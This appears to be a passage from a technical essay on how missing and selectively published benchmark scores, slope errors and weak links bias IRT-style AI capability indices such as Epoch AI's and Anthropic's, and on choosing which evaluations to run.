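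DeMars (2002), in *Incomplete data and item parameter estimates under JMLE and MML*, found errors in the same direction with longer tests. Zhang (2020), in *Item Parameter Estimation Using Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation Under Targeted Testing Design*, reports that the simulation used two groups of 1,000 pupils, with means of either ±0.5 or ±1, and two 60-item test forms that shared 20 items. When the fit ignored the group difference, the difficulty estimates were too high for items on the easier form and too low for items on the harder form. Including the group information removed most of the bias.

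The slopes can be wrong too. *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection* (Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, 2024) reports a simulation of three groups of 20,000 test takers, with mean abilities of −1, 0 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group. Everyone took one block of 16 to 18 items from a shared set and another block matched to their group's level. When the model assumed a single ability distribution for all three groups, its difficulty estimates were on average 0.10 too high for the easy items and 0.10 too low for the hard items, and its slopes for the matched items were 0.15 to 0.20 too low. With a separate distribution for each group, the average errors were at most 0.05 for difficulties and 0.03 for slopes.

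The slopes come out too low because the fit assumes more variation in ability within each group than there really is. Two test takers in the weak group may differ by a few points on the shared block, partly through luck. If the assumed standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.6, the fit attributes too much of that difference to ability. The higher scorer does only slightly better on the easy items, so the estimated slopes understate how much success on those items depends on ability.

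Time limits produce a milder version of the problem. If slow pupils tend to be weaker, mostly stronger pupils answer the last items on a test, and a fit that assumes one average ability for all pupils will make those items look too easy. Dai (2025) reports that Mislevy and Wu (1988), in *Inferring Examinee Ability When Some Item Responses Are Missing*, found only slight bias in item parameters from time limits. An unfinished test still has many items that everyone reached, whereas a new AI benchmark may share only a few models with the old ones.

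These results show the direction of the bias better than its likely size for AI. Zhang points out that earlier studies used large groups and only two test forms, while a score matrix may have a few dozen models and many patterns of gaps. Having more benchmarks in common would remove the bias, but adding more models of the same kinds would not, because the error comes from the assumed average.

#### When grouping the models makes things worse

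When groups of models took different benchmarks, giving each group its own average is right only if the testers chose benchmarks based on something outside the score matrix, such as release dates. If they chose based on scores in the matrix, one shared distribution can be correct. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) discusses adaptive tests, where a pupil's earlier answers determine the next questions and the resulting gaps are ignorable.

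Jewsbury and colleagues also simulated this case. They drew 60,000 test takers from a single bell curve and sent each one to an easy, medium or hard block based on their answers to the first block. Fitting one distribution to all of them gave nearly unbiased results. Fitting a separate distribution to each block's takers made the easy items look 0.33 too easy and the slopes of the matched items 0.67 to 0.81 too steep. The second fit used the same answers both as evidence about each test taker and to define the groups, which exaggerated the differences between the groups.

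An analyst can therefore reasonably group models by release period if testers chose models by release date. But if testers ran the hard benchmarks only on models that had scored at least 80% on an older one, grouping models by whether they reached that score would produce the same error as in the simulation.

### Scores that are all near zero

A benchmark can also have a badly estimated difficulty when all the abilities are right. Rearranging the formula for the expected score p gives

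```
D = C − logit(p) / α
```

At a score of 50% the logit is zero, so the difficulty equals the model's ability whatever the slope. Further from 50%, the slope matters more and more. Here are the difficulties implied by different scores from a model of ability 2:

| Score | Difficulty if the slope is 1 | Difficulty if the slope is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
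| 2% | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 4.3 |

A model could therefore score 2% on a benchmark that is moderately above its ability and has a steep slope, or on one that is far above its ability and has a shallow slope. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130. If it scored 2% on a new benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would be about 149 with ARC-AGI's slope and about 179 with WeirdML's. That 30-point difference is larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

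Scores from two models of different ability can in principle determine the slope, which is how fast scores rise with ability, but when both scores are near zero the estimate depends on a handful of correct answers. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, a model of ability 2 gets four right (2%), and a model of ability 1 gets two right (1%). The logits are −3.89 and −4.60, so the slope is 0.70 and the difficulty is 7.5. If the weaker model had got one question right instead of two, the slope would have been 1.40 and the difficulty 4.8, about 2.7 units lower.

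Old models' scores add little information about a hard benchmark's difficulty. If a model is expected to score 0.1% and gets 0%, the result shows only that the benchmark is hard for that model, which would also be true if the difficulty were several units higher.

Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks somewhat, because few models do well on them and so most scores are on the flat part of the S-shaped curve. These benchmarks also have much wider error bars, which show how far an estimate can move before the fit's total error rises by 5%. On the flat part, an estimate can move a long way before that happens. In the table above, raising the difficulty from 5.9 to 6.6 at slope 1 changes the expected score by one percentage point.

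The flat curve makes the difficulty estimates uncertain, and two other effects can make them too high. First, at low scores, an error that lowers the score changes the estimate more than an equal error that raises it. If the true score is 2% and the model happens to score 1%, the implied difficulty at slope 1 rises by 0.7, whereas a score of 3% lowers it by only 0.4. One-point errors in either direction therefore raise the estimate on average. Second, a fitted slope that is too low raises the estimate further. If the true slope is 2 and the fit uses 1, a score of 2% makes the estimated difficulty about two units too high.

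Other features of a fit can bias difficulties in the opposite direction. A penalty pulls extreme difficulties towards the middle, and a fitted slope that is too steep makes a benchmark look too easy. Ho and colleagues don't estimate the size of the error, so their view is best treated as an informed judgement about its likely direction.

This problem usually goes away with time, because once a model scores around 50% on a benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty is close to that model's ability and the slope hardly affects the estimate. An analyst with dated copies of the score matrix can check whether difficulty estimates for earlier benchmarks tended to fall as models reached that score. If they did, that would support Ho and colleagues' view.

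Benchmarks that are too easy have the same problem in reverse. If a model of ability 3 scores 98%, the estimated difficulty is −0.9 at slope 1 but 1.1 at slope 2. Unlike benchmarks that are too hard, old benchmarks may have mid-range scores from older models, because they were once hard. An analyst who drops sparsely tested older models to make the matrix denser can lose those scores and be left with only scores near 100%.

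Epoch AI guards against uninformative scores mainly by setting requirements for models. For an index limited to one domain, for example, a model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the domain's benchmarks. This kind of rule makes ability estimates more reliable, but it doesn't ensure that every benchmark has mid-range scores. A model can qualify through older benchmarks and still score 1% on the newest one. Mid-range scores are therefore worth counting for each benchmark as well as for each model.

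### Low scores that nobody publishes

Selective publication makes a benchmark look easier because the published scores are too high for the models' capabilities. Suppose that a benchmark has difficulty 2 and slope 1, that each score is equally likely to fall 10 points above or below the curve, and that developers publish only scores of at least 20%.

- A model of ability 0 should score 12%. It actually scores 2% or 22%, and only the 22% appears. That score implies a difficulty of 1.3.
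- A model of ability 1 should score 27%. It scores 17% or 37%, and only the 37% appears, which implies a difficulty of 1.5.
- A model of ability 2 should score 50%. It scores 40% or 60%, and both appear. Together they imply the correct difficulty of 2.

Withholding low scores biases the estimated difficulty when noise can move a model's score across the cutoff, so the error depends on both the noise and the cutoff. If scores varied by only 5 points either way, the model of ability 0 would score 7% or 17% and never appear. The model of ability 1 would score 22% or 32% and always appear, so its average and the estimated difficulty would both be correct.

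In a full index fit, part of the error can end up in parameters other than the difficulty, such as the slope. If the analyst holds the slope at 1 and has equal numbers of visible scores at the three ability levels, averaging the implied difficulties gives about 1.6. If the slope is free, the best straight line through the three average logits has a slope of 0.64 and a difficulty of 1.9. The difficulty is nearly right, but the benchmark seems to distinguish poorly between weak and strong models. Without the models of ability 2, the line through the remaining points has a slope of 0.73 and a difficulty of 1.7.

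The error can also affect the ability estimates. If a weak model has many other scores, its ability is estimated precisely, so a lucky result mostly lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty. If it has only three or four other scores, the lucky result also raises its estimated ability, and more so if the developer selectively withholds scores on those other benchmarks too.

School testers face the same problem when pupils skip questions they would have got wrong. According to Winsteps' *Missing data*, a help page for a program that fits Rasch models, most gaps have little effect on the estimates, but gaps do matter when incorrect answers are recorded as missing, which is much like a developer leaving out a poor result.

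Difficulty estimates are most likely to be distorted for benchmarks with mostly developer-reported scores, noisy results, and many models near the level at which a score becomes embarrassing. This bias doesn't arise when an independent evaluator publishes every result, even if the evaluator tests only some models, as long as the choice of models doesn't depend on the results.

### Guessing and faulty questions

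Two ordinary properties of benchmarks can look like the effects of missing scores. One is guessing. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If the benchmark otherwise has difficulty 2 and slope 1, the expected score is

```
0.25 + 0.75 × σ(C − 2)
```

A model of ability 0 then scores 34%, and putting that raw score into the basic formula gives a difficulty of 0.7. A model of ability 2 scores 62.5%, which gives a difficulty of 1.5. The benchmark looks too easy, especially when its difficulty is estimated from the weakest models, and the fitted slope will be too low. Selective publication produces the same pattern.

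The other is faulty questions, which, as Ho and colleagues point out, limit the highest score a model can reach. If 10% of the questions have wrong answers in the key, and a model that solves a question correctly never matches a wrong key, scores level off at 90%. On a benchmark of difficulty 2, a model of ability 4 should score 88% but gets 79%, which implies a difficulty of 2.7. For a model of ability 6, the implied difficulty is 4.0. The benchmark looks harder than it is and its slope looks too low, even though no scores are missing.

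Epoch AI's rescaling corrects for both guessing and known error rates. In the guessing example, the corrected score for the model of ability 0 is (0.34 − 0.25)/0.75, or 12%, which gives the right difficulty. Near the 25% floor, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the raw score. A raw score of 26% becomes 1.3% and one of 27% becomes 2.7%, so a one-point error changes the implied difficulty by about 0.7 units at slope 1.

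Comparing developers' scores with independent ones can distinguish the effects of guessing from those of selective publication, because guessing raises weak models' scores by the same amount whoever runs the test. The best evidence of faulty questions is an audit of the benchmark's questions, since a 90% ceiling on scores looks much like the effect of a few very hard questions.

Several of these errors may affect the same new benchmark. Withheld scores and a penalty would make it look too easy, while faulty questions and a slope that is too low would make it look too hard. These errors won't necessarily cancel out, and any remaining error carries over to the estimated abilities of the newest models, which depend heavily on the estimated difficulties of the newest benchmarks.

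### Gaps that do no harm

The diagonal pattern of old models on old benchmarks and new models on new ones doesn't distort difficulties by itself. In the earlier example, the weak and strong models share one benchmark of difficulty 0, and this time the fit gives every model its own ability, with no shared average and no penalty. The weak models score 27% on the common benchmark and 50% on the easy one, so the easy benchmark is one unit below the common one. The strong models score 73% on the common benchmark and 50% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is one unit above the common one. The fit therefore recovers the full two-unit gap between the easy and hard benchmarks, even though no weak model took the hard one.

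Psychometricians call this approach joint maximum likelihood because it estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. According to DeMars, it easily handles gaps that aren't random, such as those that arise when two groups take different test forms. Winsteps uses it partly for this reason. For each person and each item, the program compares the observed total score with the expected one. It computes both totals from the same filled cells, so an empty cell affects neither.

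This works only if release dates alone determine the gaps, so that nobody has picked out lucky scores. The slopes also have to be right. If the common benchmark's true slope is 2, the weak models score 12% on it and the strong ones 88%. An analyst who assumes a slope of 1 will place the weak models two units below the common benchmark and the strong ones two units above, which doubles the gap between the easy and hard benchmarks from two units to four.

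With a full table, the analyst could notice the mistake, because a gap of four units means weak models should score 2% on the hard benchmark, but they would actually score 12%. When those cells are empty, the analyst has no scores that would show the slope is wrong.

Random error also affects the estimated gap, which will be too wide if the weak models happen to do badly on the common benchmark and too narrow if they happen to do well. Neither is more likely in advance when the scores are in the middle of the range. Eggen and Verhelst also note that joint estimation doesn't give consistent item difficulties as the number of pupils grows, because every new pupil adds another unknown ability. This problem affects complete tables too, and filling the empty corner with more models would not fix it.

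## How errors in difficulty bend the ability trend

An analyst who knows a benchmark's difficulty and slope can work out a model's ability directly from its score. Solving the formula for ability gives

```
C = D + logit(p) / α
```

If a benchmark's estimated difficulty is 0.3 too low, the estimated ability of every model measured only on that benchmark is also 0.3 too low. In the example with four models, model 4 scores 50% on Y, which has difficulty 3, and model 3 scores 27%. If an analyst estimates Y's difficulty at 2.7, model 4's estimated ability falls from 3 to 2.7 and model 3's from 2 to 1.7, so the gap between them is still one unit. Errors in difficulty therefore matter mainly when comparing models tested on different benchmarks, as models released years apart usually are.

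A model with several scores gets a weighted average of the abilities that the scores imply, so its error is the same weighted average of the errors in difficulty:

```
error in C = Σ_b w_b · (error in D_b),   where the weights w_b add up to 1
```

With four equally weighted benchmarks and independent difficulty errors of about 0.3, the typical error in ability falls to 0.15. Averaging doesn't help if all four errors are in the same direction. If a penalty has made every recent benchmark look 0.3 too easy, a recent model's estimated ability will be 0.3 too low, however many of those benchmarks it was tested on.

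The weights are also very unequal. Epoch AI assumes that the noise in a score p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so it shrinks as the score approaches 0 or 1. For benchmarks with equal slopes and noise levels, a score's weight is then roughly proportional to p(1 − p). If a new model scores 97% on an old benchmark and 50% on a new one, the new benchmark gets about 90% of the weight in the model's ability estimate. Ability estimates for the newest models therefore depend mostly on the newest benchmarks, whose difficulties are the least certain.

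An index estimates abilities and difficulties together, so errors in the abilities also affect the difficulties. Epoch AI reports that ability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in its fit. Two models therefore share some of their error, and their separate intervals are a poor guide to the uncertainty in the gap between them. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison between models as one benefit of Epoch AI's new method.

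An error in the slope, by contrast, stretches or shrinks the estimated distance between models on the same benchmark. In the earlier example, a score of 2% from a model of ability 2 put a benchmark's difficulty at 5.9 with a slope of 1 and at 3.9 with a slope of 2. If the model's successor scores 50% a year later, its ability equals that difficulty, so the same scores imply a gain of 3.9 with a slope of 1 but 1.9 with a slope of 2.

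### Chains of benchmarks

Models from 2022 and 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common. The 2022 models share benchmarks with models from 2023, which share others with models from 2024, and so on. The estimated ability gap between the 2022 and 2026 models is the sum of these steps, and each step has its own linking error.

If there are three links with independent errors of about 0.1 units each, the total error is

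```
√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.17 units
```

Ho and colleagues found that frontier models improve by 0.55 units a year, so that error equals about four months of progress. If the chain covers three years, it adds an error of about 0.06 units a year to the trend. A 95% interval for this error alone would extend about 0.11 either side of the estimate, making it roughly as wide as their published interval (0.45 to 0.67). The 0.1 is only an illustration, but it shows that link errors don't have to be very large to matter.

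The error grows when an analyst converts abilities into time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation

```
time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)
```

so adding 0.17 units to a model's ability multiplies its time horizon by about 1.9.

Random linking errors matter less over longer periods. Six links over six years would give a total error of 0.24 units, or 0.04 a year. Systematic errors don't shrink this way. If every step comes out a tenth too short, the whole distance is a tenth too short, however many steps there are. With steps of 0.55 units, the shortfall is 0.17 over three steps, about the same as the random error, and 0.33 over six, where the random error is only 0.24.

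Errors in the unit of measurement can compound. The fit estimates the slope of an intermediate benchmark from models whose abilities were estimated partly on older benchmarks, then uses that slope to measure newer models. Suppose each benchmark in this chain makes later distances a tenth too small. Three equal steps would then come out at 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 of their true length, so steady progress would look like a slowdown. If each made them a tenth too large, the steps would come out at 1.10, 1.21 and 1.33, and progress would seem to accelerate.

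### Where the uncertainty ends up

If every distance on the scale is too short by the same factor, the ratio between two rates of progress doesn't change. Epoch AI's scale removes such an error because it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only uneven errors remain, and much of the resulting uncertainty is in the ability estimates for models far from those two.

The table published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025, shows this clearly:

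| Model | Release | Index value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 91.4 | 65.6 to 100.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | none, by convention |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | none, by convention |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 150.3 | 148.8 to 152.0 |

The interval for GPT-4 is 18 points wide, almost as much as the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The central values rise by 3.3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 17.7 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which looks like a fivefold acceleration. If GPT-4 were at the bottom of its interval, the first rate would be 12 points a year and the acceleration only about 1.5-fold. If it were at the top, GPT-4 would be ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the first rate would be negative.

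A trend fitted to many models is much steadier than this three-model comparison because it averages out errors that affect only GPT-4. It doesn't remove an error in the links that shifts the ability estimates of all 2022 and 2023 models together.

### The effect on a forecast date

In the fit by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 is at 2.65, and their forecast for October 2028 is 4.4, which is 1.75 units higher. At 0.55 units a year, that increase takes 3.2 years. An analyst whose estimated slope is 10% too low would use 0.495 units a year and get 3.5 years, about four months longer.

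This assumes that the target really is 1.75 units away. If the analyst defines it as "another jump like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5", and the fit has also shortened that jump by a tenth, the errors cancel and the date is right. If the target is a score of 50% on a very hard benchmark, an error in that benchmark's difficulty moves the date even when the trend is correct. Overestimating the difficulty by 0.3 units adds about six and a half months. Since Ho and colleagues probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, forecasts of this kind would be too late.

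The choice of period can matter more than any of these errors. Ho and colleagues left data from before 2023 out of their main analysis because few models from those years had enough scores. When they put back about 100 older scores, the trend fell to 0.42 units a year (95% interval 0.37 to 0.46), and at that rate the same 1.75 units would take 4.2 years. Progress may have been slower before 2023, or weak links may have placed the earliest models too close to the later ones. They warn that their estimates for some of these early models are especially unreliable.

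### Which way each error bends the trend

The table pairs each error in difficulty from the previous section with its effect on the trend. "Too flat" means the index understates the rate of progress.

| Source of error | Effect on difficulties | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| The fit assumes one average ability for all models, or uses a strong penalty | New benchmarks look too easy and old ones too hard | Too flat |
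| The slope of a common benchmark is too low | New benchmarks look too hard and old ones too easy | Too steep |
| The slope of a common benchmark is too high | New benchmarks look too easy and old ones too hard | Too flat |
| Nearly all scores on a new benchmark are close to zero | The benchmark probably looks too hard | Too steep if the newest models depend on it, otherwise little effect |
| Developers withhold low scores | The benchmark looks too easy | Undetermined: models with complete results come out too weak, and models with lucky published scores too strong |
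| The fit ignores guessing | The benchmark looks too easy and its slope too low | Undetermined: the low slope stretches gaps between models, but guessing lifts the weakest ones |
| The fit ignores faulty questions | The benchmark looks too hard and its slope too low | Undetermined: the low slope stretches gaps, but the ceiling holds back the strongest models |
| A link has random error | Either direction | Either direction |
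| Gaps depend only on release dates, and each model has its own free ability | None | None |

The effect of withheld scores depends on which generation of models they come from. If developers cherry-picked the scores they reported on older benchmarks, older models would look too strong and the trend would look too flat. If developers have become more selective since then, the bias could instead make the trend look too steep.

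In the 2025 fit, the penalty flattens the trend, while the near-zero scores on the newest benchmarks may steepen it. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### Abilities that nobody measures any more

Sometimes the link between old and new models is missing altogether for one kind of skill. A September 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index gives each model four abilities instead of one, including one for older question-answering tests. The eight benchmarks that define this ability most clearly had no scores from any model released after mid-2024. By then, most models tested on them scored around 90%.

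The fit still gives recent models a value for question-answering ability, although they have no scores on the benchmarks that measure it. Only 6% of the score matrix was filled, and the fit produced a single set of four abilities only after its builders added further assumptions. One of these tends to place each new release in a model family above the previous one. Recent models' values for question answering come from such assumptions, so a chart of them over time would probably slope upwards even if the models had stopped improving at it or had got worse. The builders sensibly left this ability out of their forecasts.

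Even with the added assumptions, the positions of some older models remained unclear. Six of ten runs reached one solution, and the other four reached another that explained the scores equally well. The four runs rated nine models from 2022 and 2023 higher in long agentic task ability than the six did, and nine small models from 2023 and 2024 lower. They also placed the human comparison groups differently, and the forecast dates for matching those groups moved by months or years.

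An index that gives each model a single ability has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Such an index implies that today's best models would get nearly everything right on the old tests. That is probably true, but if nobody runs the tests, there are no scores to check it against.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues found the April 2024 speed-up by fitting two connected straight lines to the abilities of frontier models, estimating the point where the lines met from the data. The second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first (0.689 units a year against 0.352), just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. Including data from before 2023 left the break in mid-2024 and lowered the ratio to about 1.7.

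Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data, typically with 600 models and 30 benchmarks. When the growth rate of abilities doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. It also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the method caught every real doubling, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability to about 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which should then be checked against other evidence.

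The false-alarm rate could be higher for a real score matrix. In the simulation, each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the team then dropped scores below 5% or above 95%. Dropping extreme scores removes some old models from hard benchmarks, but the simulation did not include testers choosing benchmarks by release date or withholding bad results. It therefore did not test the method on the main pattern of gaps in real data.

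#### The case for an artefact

The date of the break is suspicious because it coincides with a change in the supply of benchmarks. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out in April 2024 or later, and none came out in the four months before that. Steady progress will look like an acceleration if weak links between old and new benchmarks compress the distances among the earlier models, or if poorly estimated slopes stretch the distances among the later ones. Every index built from the same scores would have the same bend, so agreement between such indices would be weak evidence that the acceleration is real.

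The artefact would have to be large, though. If the true rate was 0.689 units a year throughout, the fit must have missed about half of the progress made before April 2024 and almost none afterwards. The school simulations showed that a badly specified fit can miss that much when it relies on a single common test, but most AI models in the 2025 fit were connected by more than one benchmark.

#### The comparison with METR

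The best reply to the concern that errors in difficulty may have produced the speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the time horizons of AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, not by how well other AI models do, so its scale doesn't depend on a chain of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues report that METR's researchers also saw a possible speed-up in 2024, with the doubling time of time horizons falling from seven months to four. Under the formula that relates ability to time horizon, the two growth rates in the index correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months.

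Some of that agreement is built in, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's results. The change in speed is better evidence. If the index had halved the early gains, the plot of ability against the logarithm of the time horizon would bend. A straight line fits fairly well (R² = 0.85), though that doesn't rule out a smaller bend.

Epoch AI compared its index with METR's time horizons and found that both started to grow faster in 2024, but by different amounts. The index started to rise 90% faster in April, and the time horizons started to grow 40% faster in October.

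Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found acceleration in an index of mathematics benchmarks fitted to individual questions. It found none in an index based only on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, where a single straight line fitted best. The WeirdML V2 result matters for the artefact argument because an index built from one benchmark also needs no links between benchmarks. Epoch AI offers two explanations for it. The first is that WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained for. The second is that it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

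METR's results are also less independent than they appear. The three measures that sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models intensively. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, similarly suggests that METR's results and Anthropic's version of the index may agree because both give a lot of weight to agentic coding. Such agreement is good evidence that progress on these tasks sped up, but weaker evidence about general ability, which the index is supposed to measure.

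It is also unclear how long the speed-up lasted. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the series for tasks that models complete 80% of the time appears to stagnate after GPT-4, then show a burst of improvement, then return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI prefers a description with both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times faster for reasoning models. Fitting two straight lines is a poor way to distinguish a jump from a lasting change in speed when there are only a few frontier models on either side of the break.

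I would not dismiss the acceleration as an artefact, but the figure of 1.95 deserves much less trust than its direction.

### Anthropic's index and its sparse link

Anthropic uses a modified version of Epoch AI's index to check whether its own progress is speeding up. The system card published with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 describes a score matrix of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal. Anthropic acknowledges that only a few shared evaluations and models link the internal scores to the external ones, so it calls its version the AECI and warns against comparing its values directly with Epoch AI's.

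The effect of the sparse link depends on the comparison. If all Claude models were scored on the same internal benchmarks, an error in the link would move them up or down together and leave the trend among them unchanged. But if older Claude models have mainly public scores and newer ones mainly internal scores, an error would shift the newer models relative to the older ones and distort the trend. Outsiders can't tell which case holds, because many of the benchmarks are not public.

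Anthropic fitted two lines to its most capable models, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. A wide range is to be expected, because the later line depends heavily on one model. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through eight earlier Claude models. That line rose 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above the same line.

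The position of Mythos Preview is uncertain because most benchmarks in the matrix were too easy for it. Anthropic calculated the model's error bars from 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars reflect how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks, but they do not include any error that all 100 refits share, such as a biased link.

*Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimizes more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its models' values. Older models offer a limited check. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses how AI companies could use shared measurements to decide when to slow down, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the AECI values from that article. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on both scales, so the others can be set side by side:

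| Model | Anthropic's AECI | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 | 141.6 |
| o1 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 149 | 146.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores slightly lower on Anthropic's scale than on Epoch AI's, so this comparison shows no sign of inflation. However, these models all score well below Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's matrix includes many of the same public scores as Epoch AI's. The gap between o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 9 points on Anthropic's scale and about 5 on Epoch AI's. At 13.6 points a year, that difference of about 4 points equals about three and a half months of progress, which would matter if companies agreed to pause at a common value of such an index.

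## Running the missing evaluations that matter most

Anthropic could strengthen the sparse link between internal and public benchmarks in its index by running its internal benchmarks on more of the models that already have many public scores. The same approach works for any score matrix. Other ways of handling gaps rely on assumptions about the missing scores, while a new run measures them directly. Few evaluators can afford to run every missing evaluation, so they have to choose the ones that will help most.

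### How much one run can add

A question reveals most about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information. If p is the chance of a right answer, one question adds

```
information about C = α² · p(1 − p)
```

The formula comes from the log-likelihood, whose derivative with respect to C is α(y − p) for an answer y (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The variance of that derivative is α²p(1 − p). *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that information is highest for questions whose difficulty is close to the model's ability.

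At slope 1, a question adds 0.25 units of information if the model is expected to score 50% and 0.02 if it is expected to score 2%, so it takes about 13 questions at 2% to match one at 50%. The standard error of an ability estimated from n questions is 1/√(n × information per question). For 200 questions, that is 0.14 ability units at 50% and 0.51 at 2%.

A steep slope makes a benchmark more informative only for models whose ability is near its difficulty. ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult on Epoch AI's scale, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. For a model whose ability equals that difficulty, ARC-AGI gives about seven times as much information per question. GPT-4's ability is about 20 points lower. It should score about 2% on ARC-AGI and 17% on WeirdML, and WeirdML gives more information about it.

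### Runs that join two generations

The best benchmark for linking an old model to a new one is usually one whose difficulty falls between their abilities. Suppose the models are four units apart in ability and the slope is 1. On a benchmark halfway between them, they should score 12% and 88%, and the estimated gap has a variance of 19/n for n questions. On a benchmark whose difficulty equals the new model's ability, they should score 2% and 50%, and the variance is 61/n. The second benchmark needs about three times as many questions for the same precision.

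Current flagship models score close to 100% on many old benchmarks, so small current models are often better for linking old benchmarks to new ones. A small model might score 60% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, which helps to place both on the same scale. At least two such models, of different ability, are needed to determine the benchmarks' slopes. Flagship models are still worth running on abandoned benchmarks, such as the question-answering tests that no model released after mid-2024 has taken. A score of 95% would provide little information about overall ability, but it would show that the model still has the skill.

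An analyst can also rank candidate runs by how much they would reduce the uncertainty in a particular result. Let G be the ability gap of interest, such as the gap between GPT-4 and the newest model. If the slopes are known and errors are roughly normal, running benchmark b on model m reduces the variance of G by

```
Cov(G, C_m − D_b)² / (Var(C_m − D_b) + 1/w),   where w = n · α² · p(1 − p)
```

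A run therefore helps most when the model's capability relative to the benchmark's difficulty, C_m − D_b, is uncertain and strongly correlated with the gap, G. Suppose both quantities have a standard error of 0.30 and their correlation is 0.8. A 200-question run with an expected score of 50% would reduce the standard error of G to 0.21, while one with an expected score of 2% would reduce it only to 0.27. A Bayesian fit like Epoch AI's already supplies the variances and covariances, so the analyst can calculate this reduction for every empty cell and divide it by the cost of the run.

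### When a near-zero score is worth having

The information formula assumes the S-shaped curve is correct, so it undervalues runs that could show the curve is wrong. In the earlier example with a wrong slope, the fit predicted 2% on the hard benchmark for weak models whose true score was 12%. Running one of these models on 100 questions would very likely expose the error, because a model with a true score of 12% gets seven or more right in 96% of such runs, compared with 0.4% for a model with a true score of 2%.

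Choosing some empty cells at random is also useful, because a random sample can show whether the missing scores are lower than the fit predicts. If individual scores typically miss their predictions by ten points, the average miss across 25 randomly chosen cells has a standard error of two points. An average five points below prediction would then be good evidence that the remaining missing scores are also lower than predicted, at least among models that evaluators can still run.

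### Gaps by design in school tests

School testers often decide in advance which scores will be missing, a practice called planned missingness. In 2007, TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science skills, had 215 mathematics items for eighth graders. According to Gonzalez and Rutkowski's *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments*, the testers divided the items into 14 blocks and gave each student a booklet with two of them. Each block appeared in two booklets, which linked the booklets together.

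A balanced incomplete block design also ensures that every pair of blocks appears together equally often. NCES's *Example of a BIB Design*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics, has five blocks in ten booklets: AB, BC, CD, DE, EA, AC, BD, CE, DA and EB. Ten equivalent groups of students each take one booklet. In general, with v blocks, k blocks per booklet and λ meetings for each pair,

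```
booklets containing each block:  r = λ(v − 1) / (k − 1)
number of booklets:              b = v · r / k
```

If each model runs three of seven benchmarks, seven patterns are enough to pair every benchmark with every other equally often. Larger designs can relax this balance. In NCES's *Example of a Partially Balanced Incomplete Block (pBIB) Design*, for example, some pairs of blocks appear together more often than others across the 16 booklets.

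An evaluator with 50 models and five groups of benchmarks could use the ten-booklet design by randomly assigning five models to each pattern. This would fill 40% of the cells, give every pair of groups five models in common, and leave scores missing completely at random. But the evaluator would also pay for many runs that are bound to score near zero. It would be cheaper to randomise within each release period, using benchmarks of suitable difficulty, and to have neighbouring periods share several benchmarks. Which scores are missing would then depend only on the recorded release dates.

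AI evaluators need more overlap than TIMSS did, because their common benchmarks have to measure large differences in ability between generations of models. TIMSS gave its booklets to randomly equivalent samples of students, so its shared blocks did not have to measure such a large difference.

### How much overlap is enough?

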